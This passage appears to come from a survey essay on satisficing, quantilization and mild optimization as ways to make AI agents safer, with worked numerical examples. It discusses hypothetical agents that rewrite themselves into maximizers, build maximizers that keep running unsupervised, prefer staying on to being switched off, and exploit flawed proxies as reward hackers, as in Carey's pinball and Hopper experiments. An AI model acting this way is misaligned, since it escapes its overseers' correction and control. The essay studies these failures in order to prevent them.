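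The seller may not lose much by guessing. A fixed price of $15,000 earns only $78 less than the best rule, though holding out for $19,000 costs her more than $1,000. In other problems, searching for the best option is infeasible. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. When he looked for a move that clearly won, instead of the best move, he could analyze each of two positions by examining fewer than 100 sequences.

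People do seem to search this way. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin) describes an experiment on incomplete search in which most subjects looked at options one after another and stopped when they found a satisfactory one. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than 60 years of research and concludes that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when people know the probabilities, but can be highly effective when they don't.

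The seller still wants as much money as she can get, and she uses a threshold to get it, so none of this is a reason to doubt her objective.

### A wine that improves forever

Sometimes no amount of searching would help, because there is no best option. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Most fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. When should you drink it?

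Whatever year you choose to drink the wine, the next would be better. But if you always wait for a better year, you never drink it, which is worse than drinking it today. Even with a perfect objective and true beliefs, you cannot choose the highest-scoring option, because every year is followed by a better one.

According to *How to think about satisficing* (Tucker, 2016), the philosopher Roy Sorensen thinks any choice in such a case is irrational. Many others find it obvious that you can reasonably pick some late date and be content.

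How much you give up by stopping depends on how the wine improves. If its quality after t years is 1 − 1/t, waiting a century gets you 99 percent of the highest conceivable quality. If its quality is t, a century gets you half of what two centuries would, and no wait gets you close to the best because quality has no upper limit. You have to stop at some point in both cases, but the objective helps you choose when only in the first.

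The skeptic can point out that real bottles break. If the wine's quality after t years is t, and there is a 5 percent chance each year of losing the bottle, then a plan to drink it after t years has an expected quality of t × 0.95ᵗ. This is highest at 19 and 20 years, which are equally good. The original wine problem is still an exception to her premise, but probably a rare one, because most practical problems contain some risk or cost of this kind, and including it usually restores a best option.

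### Three rules with one name

"Satisficing" can refer to at least three rules, and they can lead to very different choices. Suppose an agent's utility U is the number of paperclips it makes, and 9 would be enough. It could:

- search through its options and take the first that yields 9;
- maximize E[min(U, 9)], the expected value of a utility that stops rising at 9;
- accept any option for which E[U], the ordinary expected utility, is at least 9.

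| Option | E[U] | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 for certain | 1,000 | 9 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

An agent that accepts any option with E[U] of at least 9 could take any of these, including the last, which will almost certainly yield nothing. An agent that maximizes the capped utility would take only the first or the third. An agent that stops at a threshold takes the first acceptable option it finds, so its choice depends on the order of its search.

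Simon had noticed that "satisfactory" is ambiguous when results are uncertain. In a 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he gave three separate rules. The first requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, the second requires the average to be satisfactory, and the third requires the chance of an unsatisfactory outcome to be small. The bet on 10¹⁰¹ paperclips meets only the second.

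The agent with capped utility is an ordinary maximizer. If its owner has no use for a tenth paperclip, the cap belongs in the correct objective, and the skeptic has nothing to object to. But the agent still has an incentive to keep raising the probability that it has made nine paperclips, like the agent that guards its pink car. The rule that accepts any option with E[U] of at least 9 removes that incentive but permits absurd gambles.

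### Turning down something better

Simon's seller does not know whether a better offer is coming. In 1984 the philosophers Michael Slote and Philip Pettit debated the harder question of whether you may turn down a better option that you know you can have. Slote thought a moderate person may decline a snack she would enjoy because she is fine without it. Pettit accepted settling for a good enough option when you do not know what else is available, but he held that a better option always gives you some reason to choose it.

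Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing* (2015), shows why satisficing is harder to defend when the options are known. It seems reasonable to sell your house for $150,000 even if you expect that holding out would bring in more. But if a buyer offered you a choice between $150,000 and $160,000 on otherwise identical terms, taking the lower offer would be absurd. Yet if $150,000 was acceptable in the first case just because it was good enough, it should be acceptable in the second too.

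The obvious explanation is that holding out has drawbacks in the first case, such as weeks of worry, but none in the second. If so, the seller who accepts $150,000 is settling for less money in order to do best overall, as a maximizer would.

The debate also matters in ethics, where consequentialism seems to demand too much because it requires you to give up your evenings and savings whenever they would do more good elsewhere. A satisficing version would require only a good enough result. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version he considers permits people to bring about a worse result in order to prevent a better one. Suppose the rule is that curing 80 of 100 patients is enough, and a nurse is about to cure all 100. The rule lets you lock her out after the eightieth, even though this leaves 20 patients uncured and saves you no trouble.

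Some satisficers reply that you may do less than the best only to avoid a personal sacrifice. That would rule out locking the door for no reason, but Bradley argues that these versions of satisficing also fail.

### Settling for less with and without a reason

Tucker thinks the two sides have been talking about different things. In his example, Mary wants as much good as she can get but sometimes accepts less because of a competing reason, such as when the best option would violate somebody's rights or harm her family. Suzy also takes less than the best, but she only aims for enough. Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for Suzy, and adds that enough must be her ultimate aim. If she aimed for enough because she had learned that doing so made her life go best, she would be a maximizer with a good strategy.

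Tucker finds that most published defenses of satisficing defend only people who, like Mary, have competing reasons to settle for less. Slote's is one of them, because his moderate person treats not needing the snack as a reason to decline it. Mary's case poses little problem for a skeptic, since an objective can often include her competing reasons, as it included a penalty for broken promises.

Suppose Suzy can have 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and one, and she chooses 9 million. Her choice is the real challenge to maximizing. Critics say she makes a mistake, because she has a reason to take the better option and no reason to refuse it. Tucker replies that a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. On his view, the extra unit would justify taking the larger amount but doesn't require her to take it, because she will be very well off either way. The 9 million units are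 also a strong reason to choose the smaller amount. If her only options were misery and something slightly better, she would be required to choose the better one.

Tucker's reply is coherent, and he is right that critics often just assume that every reason to choose something is also a demand. But he offers it only as a defense against objections, and he says that there are currently no good arguments for satisficing of Suzy's kind. His reply is also easier to accept when the good is Suzy's own. It seems fine for her to forgo a unit of well-being, but it is much harder to believe that the nurse's colleague is free to ignore his reason to help the twentieth patient behind the locked door.

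### Enough singing and enough training

Tenenbaum looks for a better argument in the nature of people's goals. Suppose a different Mary wants to run a marathon and also loves singing. At any moment, she would rather sing for one more second than go out to train, and one second makes no noticeable difference to her training. But if she reasons this way all year, she will never be fit to run, which she finds unacceptable.

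No single second of singing was a mistake. Tenenbaum concludes that we have to judge Mary's year as a whole as well as each of her choices. At each moment she may sing or train, but over the year she must do enough of both. He denies that there is a maximum amount she could sing and still be ready to run, just as there is no best year to drink the wine. Even someone with unlimited time and intelligence could therefore only aim for "enough".

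A maximizer will answer that one second does make a difference, though a very small one. Suppose that Mary's chance of finishing rises evenly from 0 to 100 percent over 100 hours of training, or 360,000 seconds, and that finishing is worth a million times as much to her as a second of singing. Each second of training is then worth about 2.8 seconds of singing, so she should train instead of singing.

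Tenenbaum doubts that people have such exchange rates. You could get numbers from Mary by asking her to choose between imaginary lotteries over songs and races, but her answers might not reflect anything she cares about. His argument therefore depends on rejecting the skeptic's first premise, that one function can represent everything that matters. If Mary does have a definite exchange rate, there is no puzzle and no need for the notion of "enough".

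### Whether a satisficer would become a maximizer

Satisficing is attractive in AI safety because a satisficing agent might do its job and stop, instead of using everything within reach to do it slightly better. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argues that an agent may not remain a satisficer if it can rewrite itself.

His satisficer accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 9. One way to reach that figure is to turn itself into a maximizer, because, in general,

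E[U if the agent is a maximizer] ≥ E[U if the agent is a satisficer]

This holds because a satisficer sometimes passes up the decision with the highest expected utility. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents penalize maximizers. If the alternative is working out a complicated plan, the satisficer could find it easier to rewrite itself.

A commenter supplied an example in which it is the only route. Sally, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. So before the toss she expects

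½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is not enough. If she became a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

So Sally rewrites herself. She lacks reflective stability, meaning that she would choose to replace her way of making decisions with another.

The other commenters suggested several solutions. In one, Sally would choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it, so she would not need rewriting. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would behave like a maximizer anyway. That is true on this show, because only one plan reaches 9. But if losing the toss paid 9 instead of 8, she would get 9 on average by accepting the first prize and 9.5 by refusing it. Both plans would be good enough, so she could follow either.

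An agent with a capped utility would not rewrite itself either. It values 10 paperclips no more than 9, so its expected utility is 8.5 whatever it does after the toss. It would also have reason not to hand control to an uncapped maximizer, which would gamble everything on the 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance. But Armstrong pointed out that this agent is already a maximizer.

Sally could also fix her problem without becoming a maximizer, by raising her target to 10 after winning the toss. The example shows that a satisficer can have a reason to change how it decides, but not that it will usually choose the most extreme change available.

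An agent that doesn't modify its own code could still cause trouble by building a maximizer to do the work. One commenter considered this the more serious danger, because the maximizer might keep running unsupervised after the agent that built it was satisfied.

### What a satisficer does when many options will do

Armstrong came to think the deeper problem is that nobody has said what a satisficer will do. In 2015 he imagined an agent that can meet its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and stop, but it could also turn itself into a maximizer of almost anything, or convert the universe into cream cheese, before pressing the button. All these plans reach the threshold, and the rule doesn't require the agent to choose the one that does the least, though people imagine it will.

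A satisficer constantly has to choose among acceptable options, so the rule it uses to choose determines most of its behavior. A maximizer rarely needs such a rule because exact ties for first place are unusual. A designer could have the satisficer pick the plan that disturbs the world least, but then she needs a way to measure disturbance, which raises all the difficulties of the vase example. She could also have it pick at random from what people ordinarily do, as a quantilizer does.

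Another commenter suggested a target with an upper limit, where the agent scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent has a good reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, which would make far too many. In 2017 Armstrong described a class of agents that do not tend to become maximizers of U. They choose plans by a function of E[U] that rises in some places and falls in others, so a higher E[U] is not always better. But an upper limit on paperclips limits only paperclips, so the agent could still make ten and cover the planet in something else.

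Alex Turner found a different weakness in 2021. For most of the objectives they might have, satisficers, like maximizers, tend to prefer options that keep more outcomes within reach. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. The four outcomes have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which can be assigned in 24 ways. A maximizer stays on in 18 of the 24 cases, or 75 percent. A satisficer might instead pick at random between the two outcomes worth at least 3. Switching off leads to one of those two in half the cases, and the satisficer then chooses it half the time, so it also stays on 75 percent of the time.

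Lowering the agent's standards did not make it more willing to switch off, because most acceptable outcomes still require it to stay on. However, this result treats all possible objectives as equally likely. It therefore gives good reason to worry about a satisficer with an arbitrary objective, but much less reason to worry about one whose objective was chosen carefully.

### Aiming for a range

Some researchers have tried to build agents that have nothing to maximize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose task is to bring the averages of certain quantities into a permitted range, called an aspiration. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. The quantities are apples, oranges and euros, and the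 agent never combines them into a score.

With a single quantity, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Working backward from the end of the task, calculate the lowest and highest average totals that the agent could still reach after each action.
2. Pick a candidate action freely.
3. If the target is within reach after that action, take it.
4. If not, pick another action that misses in the opposite direction, and choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average come out right.
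5. See what happens, work out the target for the remaining steps, and repeat.

Suppose a robot can pick 0, 4 or 8 apples on each of two mornings, and its target is a total of 10 apples on average. On the first morning it happens to consider picking 4. Its final total could then be anywhere from 4 to 12, a range that includes 10, so it picks 4 and sets a target of 6 for the second morning. On the second morning it considers 4 again. That would be 2 too few, so it tosses a coin to choose between 4 and 8. Its total is then 8 or 12, which averages 10.

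With several quantities, the set of averages the agent can reach may have a complicated shape, so Dima and colleagues use a simpler shape inside it. For two quantities, this is a triangle whose corners are the results of three fixed plans. The agent can steer toward any target inside the triangle by mixing actions, as the robot did with its coin.

Dima and colleagues prove that the averages will end up in the permitted range if the agent has a correct model of its environment, the range is reachable, and the environment has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. The computation needed to choose each action grows only in proportion to the number of actions. They have not proved how long it takes to find the fixed plans, but simulations in random environments suggest that the time grows in proportion to the number of quantities.

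If the range extends to the maximum, the agent starts out as a satisficer. Its later targets can still have upper limits below the maximum, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

The main attraction is the freedom in step 2. A maximizer usually has only one acceptable action, while this agent often has many and can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable, or that resemble what people do in similar tasks. They also suggest avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, since that would reintroduce the dangers of maximizing. Instead, they recommend that the agent choose at random, with safer-looking actions more likely. They do not test whether these criteria make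 an agent safer.

The guarantee covers only averages. A heating system could meet a target of 20 degrees by keeping the house at 0 half the time and 40 the other half. The proof does not rule this out, although a preference for less variable totals would discourage it.

A range can be misspecified, just like an objective. The shopper's instructions set a maximum price for the fruit but no minimum, so a robot that stole ten oranges would satisfy them. And if the owner had a perfect objective, any target below its maximum would give up some of what she wanted. Aiming for a range makes more sense when someone knows what would be enough but can't say how much better each further improvement would be.

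## Quantilization and other forms of mild optimization

A satisficer can meet its target by extreme means because its rule treats every acceptable plan alike. Mild optimization researchers want an agent that does better than people ordinarily do but has a built-in reason to avoid extremes. If told to paint one car pink, such an agent would paint it and stop, whereas Arbital's maximizer would add a spare car and a second camera.

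Mild optimization differs from low impact. A low-impact agent tries to change as little as possible besides its task, but it may optimize as hard as it can to minimize those changes. A mild optimizer doesn't optimize hard for anything, but it might find an easy plan with enormous effects, such as sending one message that makes a factory paint every car it builds pink. Arbital therefore recommends combining both properties with a small, achievable goal. It also recommends designing the agent so that it won't build a maximizer to do the job, even if building one takes very little effort.

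### How a quantilizer chooses

The best-known proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* summarizes her work. A quantilizer needs an objective, a fraction q and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source, such as ordinary human behavior. It then works as follows:

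1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If the council's planners are equally likely to draw up any of 1,000 timetables, a 1 percent quantilizer picks at random from the ten that score highest. A 100 percent quantilizer would imitate the planners. As the percentage approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer restricted to timetables the planners might have drawn up.

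MIRI gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and whose objective does not penalize causing a crash. A maximizer would cause one if that were the most profitable plan. Human traders very rarely do anything that would crash the market, so a quantilizer based on their behavior would rarely do so either.

### The limit on hidden costs

Suppose that each action a has a hidden cost c(a), which the objective leaves out and which is never negative. Let D(a) be the action's probability under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer divides the probabilities of the actions it keeps by q, and gives the others zero. (If an action straddles the cutoff, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

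Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's average hidden cost, and the right side is 1/q times the base distribution's average hidden cost. It is enough to know that the trusted base distribution does little harm on average, without knowing which actions have hidden costs.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and only the highest-scoring one does hidden harm, of 1,000 units. Picking at random from all the actions does 1 unit of harm on average. A maximizer always takes the harmful action and does 1,000 units. A 1 percent quantilizer takes it one time in ten and does 100 units on average, which is exactly the limit.

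Whether this is a worthwhile trade-off depends on the scores. Suppose the harmful action scores 200, nine others score 190, and the rest score 0.

| Rule | Average score | Average hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action at random | 1.91 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2% quantilizer | 95.5 | 50 | 45.5 |
| 1% quantilizer | 191 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.5% quantilizer | 192 | 200 | −8 |
| Maximizer | 200 | 1,000 | −800 |

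The 1 percent quantilizer does best here, but an owner who sees only the scores would be tempted to lower q. Lowering q from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raises the average score by 1 but turns a good result into a slightly harmful one.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

If a rule makes an action t times as likely as the base distribution does, and all the hidden cost happens to come from that action, then the rule's average hidden cost is t times the base distribution's. A rule that guarantees at most 100 times the base cost therefore cannot make any action more than 100 times as likely.

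Within that limit, you get the highest average score by making the best-scoring action 100 times as likely, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is the 1 percent quantilizer.

An agent that always takes a single action has a much worse guarantee, even if it first deducts points for unusual actions. If the trusted source is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions, the agent makes its chosen action 1,000 times as likely. If the agent takes an action that the source never takes, there is no limit on the hidden harm, because that action adds nothing to the source's average harm, however harmful it is.

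### When there is no hidden cost

Now suppose the objective is exact, and one of the 1,000 actions is worth 1,000 while the rest are worth nothing. The maximizer gets 1,000, while the 1 percent quantilizer gets only 100 on average, with no benefit in return. If the agent's beliefs are also right, lowering q never reduces the average value, so the best quantilizer is the one closest to a maximizer.

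The inequality that limits hidden harm also limits benefits. If people would find a cure for some disease one time in a billion, a 1 percent quantilizer finds it at most one time in 10 million. Arbital raises this as a reason to doubt that quantilizing is what we want. If a good long-run future is very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer would probably not bring it about.

An exact objective does not prevent hidden losses caused by false beliefs. The agent described earlier searched 10,000 timetables without knowing that ten of its estimates were very unreliable, and by maximizing it averaged 0.2. A 1 percent quantilizer with the same timetables would pick one with an unreliable estimate only about 4 percent of the time, and would average about 2.3. So even with a perfect objective, an owner who can't correct the agent's beliefs has a good reason to quantilize.

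### When to quantilize, maximize or imitate

Objectives can leave out benefits as well as costs. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out how this changes the best choice. Carey splits an action's true value into the stated objective U and a hidden part I, which can be positive or negative. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations of the task. He assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k in these demonstrations, so people may forget to include something in the stated objective but mostly get it right in practice. He then looks for the rule that guarantees the highest true value in the worst case.

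The table below uses the same scores as before, with k equal to 1. Where hidden harm has a limit, the limit is 5.

| What the objective may leave out | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | Quantilizing | 191 − 1/0.01 = 91 |
| Benefits of any size, harms up to 5 | Maximizing | 200 − 5 = 195 |
| Benefits and harms of any size | Imitating | 1.91 − 1 = 0.91 |

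When harms are limited to 5, the maximizer cannot lose much, so taking the highest score has the better guarantee. If the limit were 500, imitating would have the better guarantee. When harms are limited in this way, a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 100 percent never has the best guarantee.

Hidden benefits can also spoil the quantilizer's guarantee, though it is less obvious why. Suppose a caretaker spends one day in 100 inspecting the boiler, which prevents explosions and has a hidden value of 1,000. On other days he makes repairs, and the dust does hidden harm of 10. The average hidden value per day is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1, so his work looks harmless overall. But if the objective counts repairs, inspection days have the lowest scores. Even a 50 percent quantilizer never inspects the boiler, and the average hidden value falls to −10. If inspections were more valuable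 and repairs more harmful, the loss could be arbitrarily large.

Quantilization suits tasks where the objective leaves out mainly those habits people use to avoid harm. It is riskier for an agent that takes over a whole job, because people do many useful things at work that nobody thought to put in the objective.

### Carey's three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, giving each agent a proxy in place of the true score. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line on the hill to its right, but the proxy rewarded it just for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey assumed the designer disliked this trick.

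Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers trained on the best human demonstrations got higher true scores than the maximizers in every task.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, a 1 percent quantilizer was substantially better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but in the other two tasks quantilizers were somewhat worse. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the quantilizer's guarantee.

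The guarantee assumes that the agent knows the base distribution and can draw from it exactly. Carey's agents had only a limited number of demonstrations, which neural networks learned to copy imperfectly. The top 1 percent of his 380 pinball games is fewer than four games, while the top 1 percent of the 3,835 Hopper demonstrations is about 38. This may help to explain the results. The experiments were small and used 2019 methods, and they are better evidence that maximizing a bad proxy fails than that quantilizing works.

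### Many small choices

The guarantee covers one choice at a time. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose an agent controls the gate of a reservoir above a town. The human operators open the gate fully in one hour out of 100, at random, which does no harm. Opening it fully for ten hours in a row would flood the town, but the operators would do that only once in 10²⁰ ten-hour periods. If opening the gate fully scores highest every hour, a 1 percent quantilizer will open it fully every hour and flood the town.

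The agent could instead quantilize once over complete ten-hour plans. The flood would be at most 100 times as likely as under the operators, and that probability is still negligible. But keeping the best 1 percent of ten-hour plans is only about as selective as keeping the best 63 percent of actions each hour. For a 1,000-hour plan, it is equivalent to keeping about the best 99.5 percent each hour, so the agent hardly improves on the operators.

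Quantilizing hour by hour keeps the original guarantee if the total harm is the sum of each hour's harm and no hour's harm depends on what happened in the others. The guarantee can fail for harms like the flood, which depend on a combination of ordinary steps.

### Finding a good base distribution

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If that distribution is based on people who would cause a disaster one time in 1,000, a 1 percent quantilizer may cause it as often as one time in ten. The distribution also has to make useful actions likely enough to be selected. Typing random letters is harmless, but the best 1 percent of the output is still gibberish. Getting a working computer program this way would require a q so small that the limit on hidden costs would be too high to be useful.

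The base distribution also determines whether a quantilizer stays mild. Armstrong argued that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer because that is one way to reach its target. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. But if one planner in 100 already lets powerful optimizing software draw up the timetable, and those timetables score highest, a 1 percent quantilizer would use the software every time.

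### Comparison with a maximizer limited to a few bits

Critics have also argued that a quantilizer is practically the same as a maximizer with very limited output. If a maximizer has to describe its plan in n bits, it can choose among about 2ⁿ plans, so its score will be roughly that of a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ.

To see why, suppose we have a numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ is good enough for the quantilizer to keep, so the first such plan almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. The maximizer can specify that plan by its number, which takes only a few more than n bits. Conversely, if the base distribution favors plans with short descriptions, the best n-bit plan has probability very roughly 1/2ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will score at least as well. By this measure, a 1 percent quantilizer corresponds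 to about 7 bits, and a one-in-a-million quantilizer to about 20.

Quantilizing may be an adequate safeguard even if restricting an AI's output is not, because two methods can achieve similar scores while differing in how much hidden harm they cause. A maximizer always chooses the same plan, which may be harmful. It would be safer if it drew a fresh random list of plans each time, because it could then choose a harmful plan only when the list included one.

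### Taking the best of n samples

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n new answers each time, and the program chooses one of them. An answer can be chosen only if it is among those n, so the method makes no answer more than n times as likely as it would be if the model wrote just one. Its average hidden cost is therefore at most n times the model's own, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

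With the 1,000 actions above, 100 random draws include the harmful one about 9.5 percent of the time, so the average hidden harm is 95. Ten thousand draws almost always include it, which makes the method no better than maximizing.

Another remedy is to correct the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, where the proxy is less reliable. Suppose an unusual answer scores 9 with a penalty of 4, and a typical one scores 7 with a penalty of 0.5. The program then picks the typical answer, by 6.5 to 5. This works if the proxy overrates unusual answers, but it will also reject some answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

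### Penalties for straying from a reference model

When developers train a model to earn a proxy reward, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The standard penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/r(x)]

Here p(x) and r(x) are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to answer x. *GARDO* (2025), which applies such penalties to image generators, gives the formula for the best model under this penalty:

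p(x) = r(x) × e^(R(x)/β) / Z

where R(x) is the proxy reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model finds two outputs equally likely, the proxy alone decides between them, even if it ranks them the wrong way round.

Unlike quantilizing, this rule sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become. Suppose a flawed answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference model, and its proxy reward is 10 points higher than every other answer's. With β at 5, the trained model gives it 0.7 percent of the time. If the gap were 40 points, the model would give it 75 percent of the time. A 1 percent quantilizer would give it at most 10 percent of the time, however high its reward.

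The chi-squared penalty is stricter because it squares the probabilities:

χ² = Σ p(x)²/r(x) − 1

| Rule, with 1,000 equally likely answers | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1% quantilizer | 4.6 | 99 |
| Always giving the same answer | 6.9 | 999 |

Always giving the same answer can cause ten times as much hidden harm as quantilizing. Its chi-squared penalty is also about ten times as large, but its KL penalty is only 50% larger. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues proved guarantees for the chi-squared penalty that the KL penalty cannot provide.

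Earlier proofs gave the chi-squared method better guarantees than best-of-n, but Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that in experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly either gave better results or needed fewer samples. To explain this, they measure success by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to one from the reference model, rather than by the average true reward used in those proofs. They prove that by this measure, best-of-n with the right n has the best possible guarantee, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse.

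The change to win rate matters for safety because a disastrous answer and a slightly dull one both count as one loss, so no answer can reduce the win rate by more than its share. This resembles Carey's case of limited harms, where a quantilizer has no advantage over a maximizer. Win rate is a reasonable measure for poems, but a poor one for instructions to a power station, where a single answer could be disastrous.

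Best-of-n exploits errors in the proxy when n is too large, even by this measure. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a version that penalizes a rule only for making an answer more than M times as likely as it is under the reference model. They prove that its performance does not decline as n grows. A quantilizer with q = 1/M never exceeds that limit, so their penalty is similar to Taylor's proposal.

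How a model reaches its final distance from the reference also matters. Some developers train with a KL penalty, make the result the new reference model, and start again. In theory, each round multiplies the model's probabilities by e^(R/β), so k rounds give the same result as training once with a penalty k times weaker. In the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), the two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but repeated resetting gave a significantly higher true reward. The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes. A formula for the final result therefore doesn't fully predict how well a penalty works.

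### Why moderate pressure can do best

If a weak penalty lets a model exploit the proxy and a strong one prevents it from improving, some level in between may be best. Marklund and colleagues, who calculated how many bits a safe objective needs, prove a result of this kind and call it Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts from policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. It then maximizes

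λ × (average proxy reward) − KL

where λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent learns nothing and does no better than its starting point.

Suppose 1,000 policies all look equally good at first. One hundred of them are worth 10 and have a proxy reward of 1. One is worth −100 and has a proxy reward of 2. The rest are worth 0 and have a proxy reward of 0.

| Pressure, λ | Average true value |
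|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.14 |
| 3 | −6.1 |
| 10 | −99.5 |

Moderate pressure mainly makes the hundred good policies more likely. Heavy pressure makes the agent choose the bad one almost every time.

The theorem states that however few bits of information about her preferences the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ beat the starting point. The only condition is that some of the policies that looked equally good are actually better than others. The theorem does not guarantee that every proxy has a useful level of pressure, or provide a way to find that level. In the example, the true value peaks at a λ between 1 and 2 while the average proxy reward keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the proxy cannot tell when the true value starts to fall.

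Average value peaks at moderate pressure only because the proxy is wrong about something. With an exact objective, the rate at which average value rises with λ equals the variance of the values of the policies the agent might choose. A variance is never negative, so more pressure never lowers the average value.

Marklund and colleagues note that developers already limit optimization pressure through penalties of this kind and by stopping training early. They also acknowledge that limiting an agent's capabilities limits how much value it can produce, and they would like methods that reduce the risk without losing that value.

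### The price of holding back

People face the same trade-off when they try to do good. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that maximizing any X means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea "unless you're really sure you have the right X". Effective altruism is a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, but its members disagree widely about what the good is and cannot reliably measure it. Karnofsky thinks the movement mostly avoids trouble because its members are moderate and don't take its central idea to extremes.

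One objection is that people who maximized correctly would avoid deceit and broken promises, since these usually defeat good aims. Karnofsky agrees that such behavior would probably be bad by most plausible standards of the good, but he doubts that this argument would persuade everyone. If even a fifth of the community's members decided that lying served the cause, the community would become much less trustworthy. Spreading the goal of maximizing something can therefore be bad for that thing.

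One reader replied that people already face strong pressure toward moderation because they want others to like them and to live normal lives, so they are more likely to forget what is valuable about maximizing than to take it too far. The reader added that uncertainty about morality and about the facts is a good reason for moderation that a maximizer can accept.

Pursuing a goal with great determination is also different from refusing to question it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists extreme optimization among the dangers fanatics pose, but defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, hatred of outsiders and a willingness to use any means. It contrasts fanatics with Martin Luther King Jr., who held views that were radical for his time but stayed open to evidence and opposed violence.

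How much people lose by optimizing only mildly depends on how good a merely safe future would be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people who care about the long term shouldn't focus only on preventing existential catastrophe. That exclusive focus would be justified if likely futures were all-or-nothing in value, but if their value varies by degrees, a future without a catastrophe may still be much worse than it could have been.

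Suppose that fully pursuing the correct objective leads to a future worth 100, and fully pursuing a wrong one leads to −100. If restraint is certain to produce a future worth 90, maximizing is better on average only if you are more than 95 percent sure that the objective is correct. If restraint produces a future worth only 5, the threshold falls to 52.5 percent.

Temporary restraint sacrifices much less value than permanent restraint. Suppose you are 90 percent sure of the objective, maximizing it is worth 100 if it is correct and −100 if it is wrong, and a permanently restrained future is worth 5. Maximizing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 on average. If ten years of restraint would reveal whether the objective is correct, and the delay would reduce the value of the best future from 100 to 99, then waiting is worth 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 5 = 89.6. This advantage depends on those ten years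 exposing any mistake while people can still act on it.
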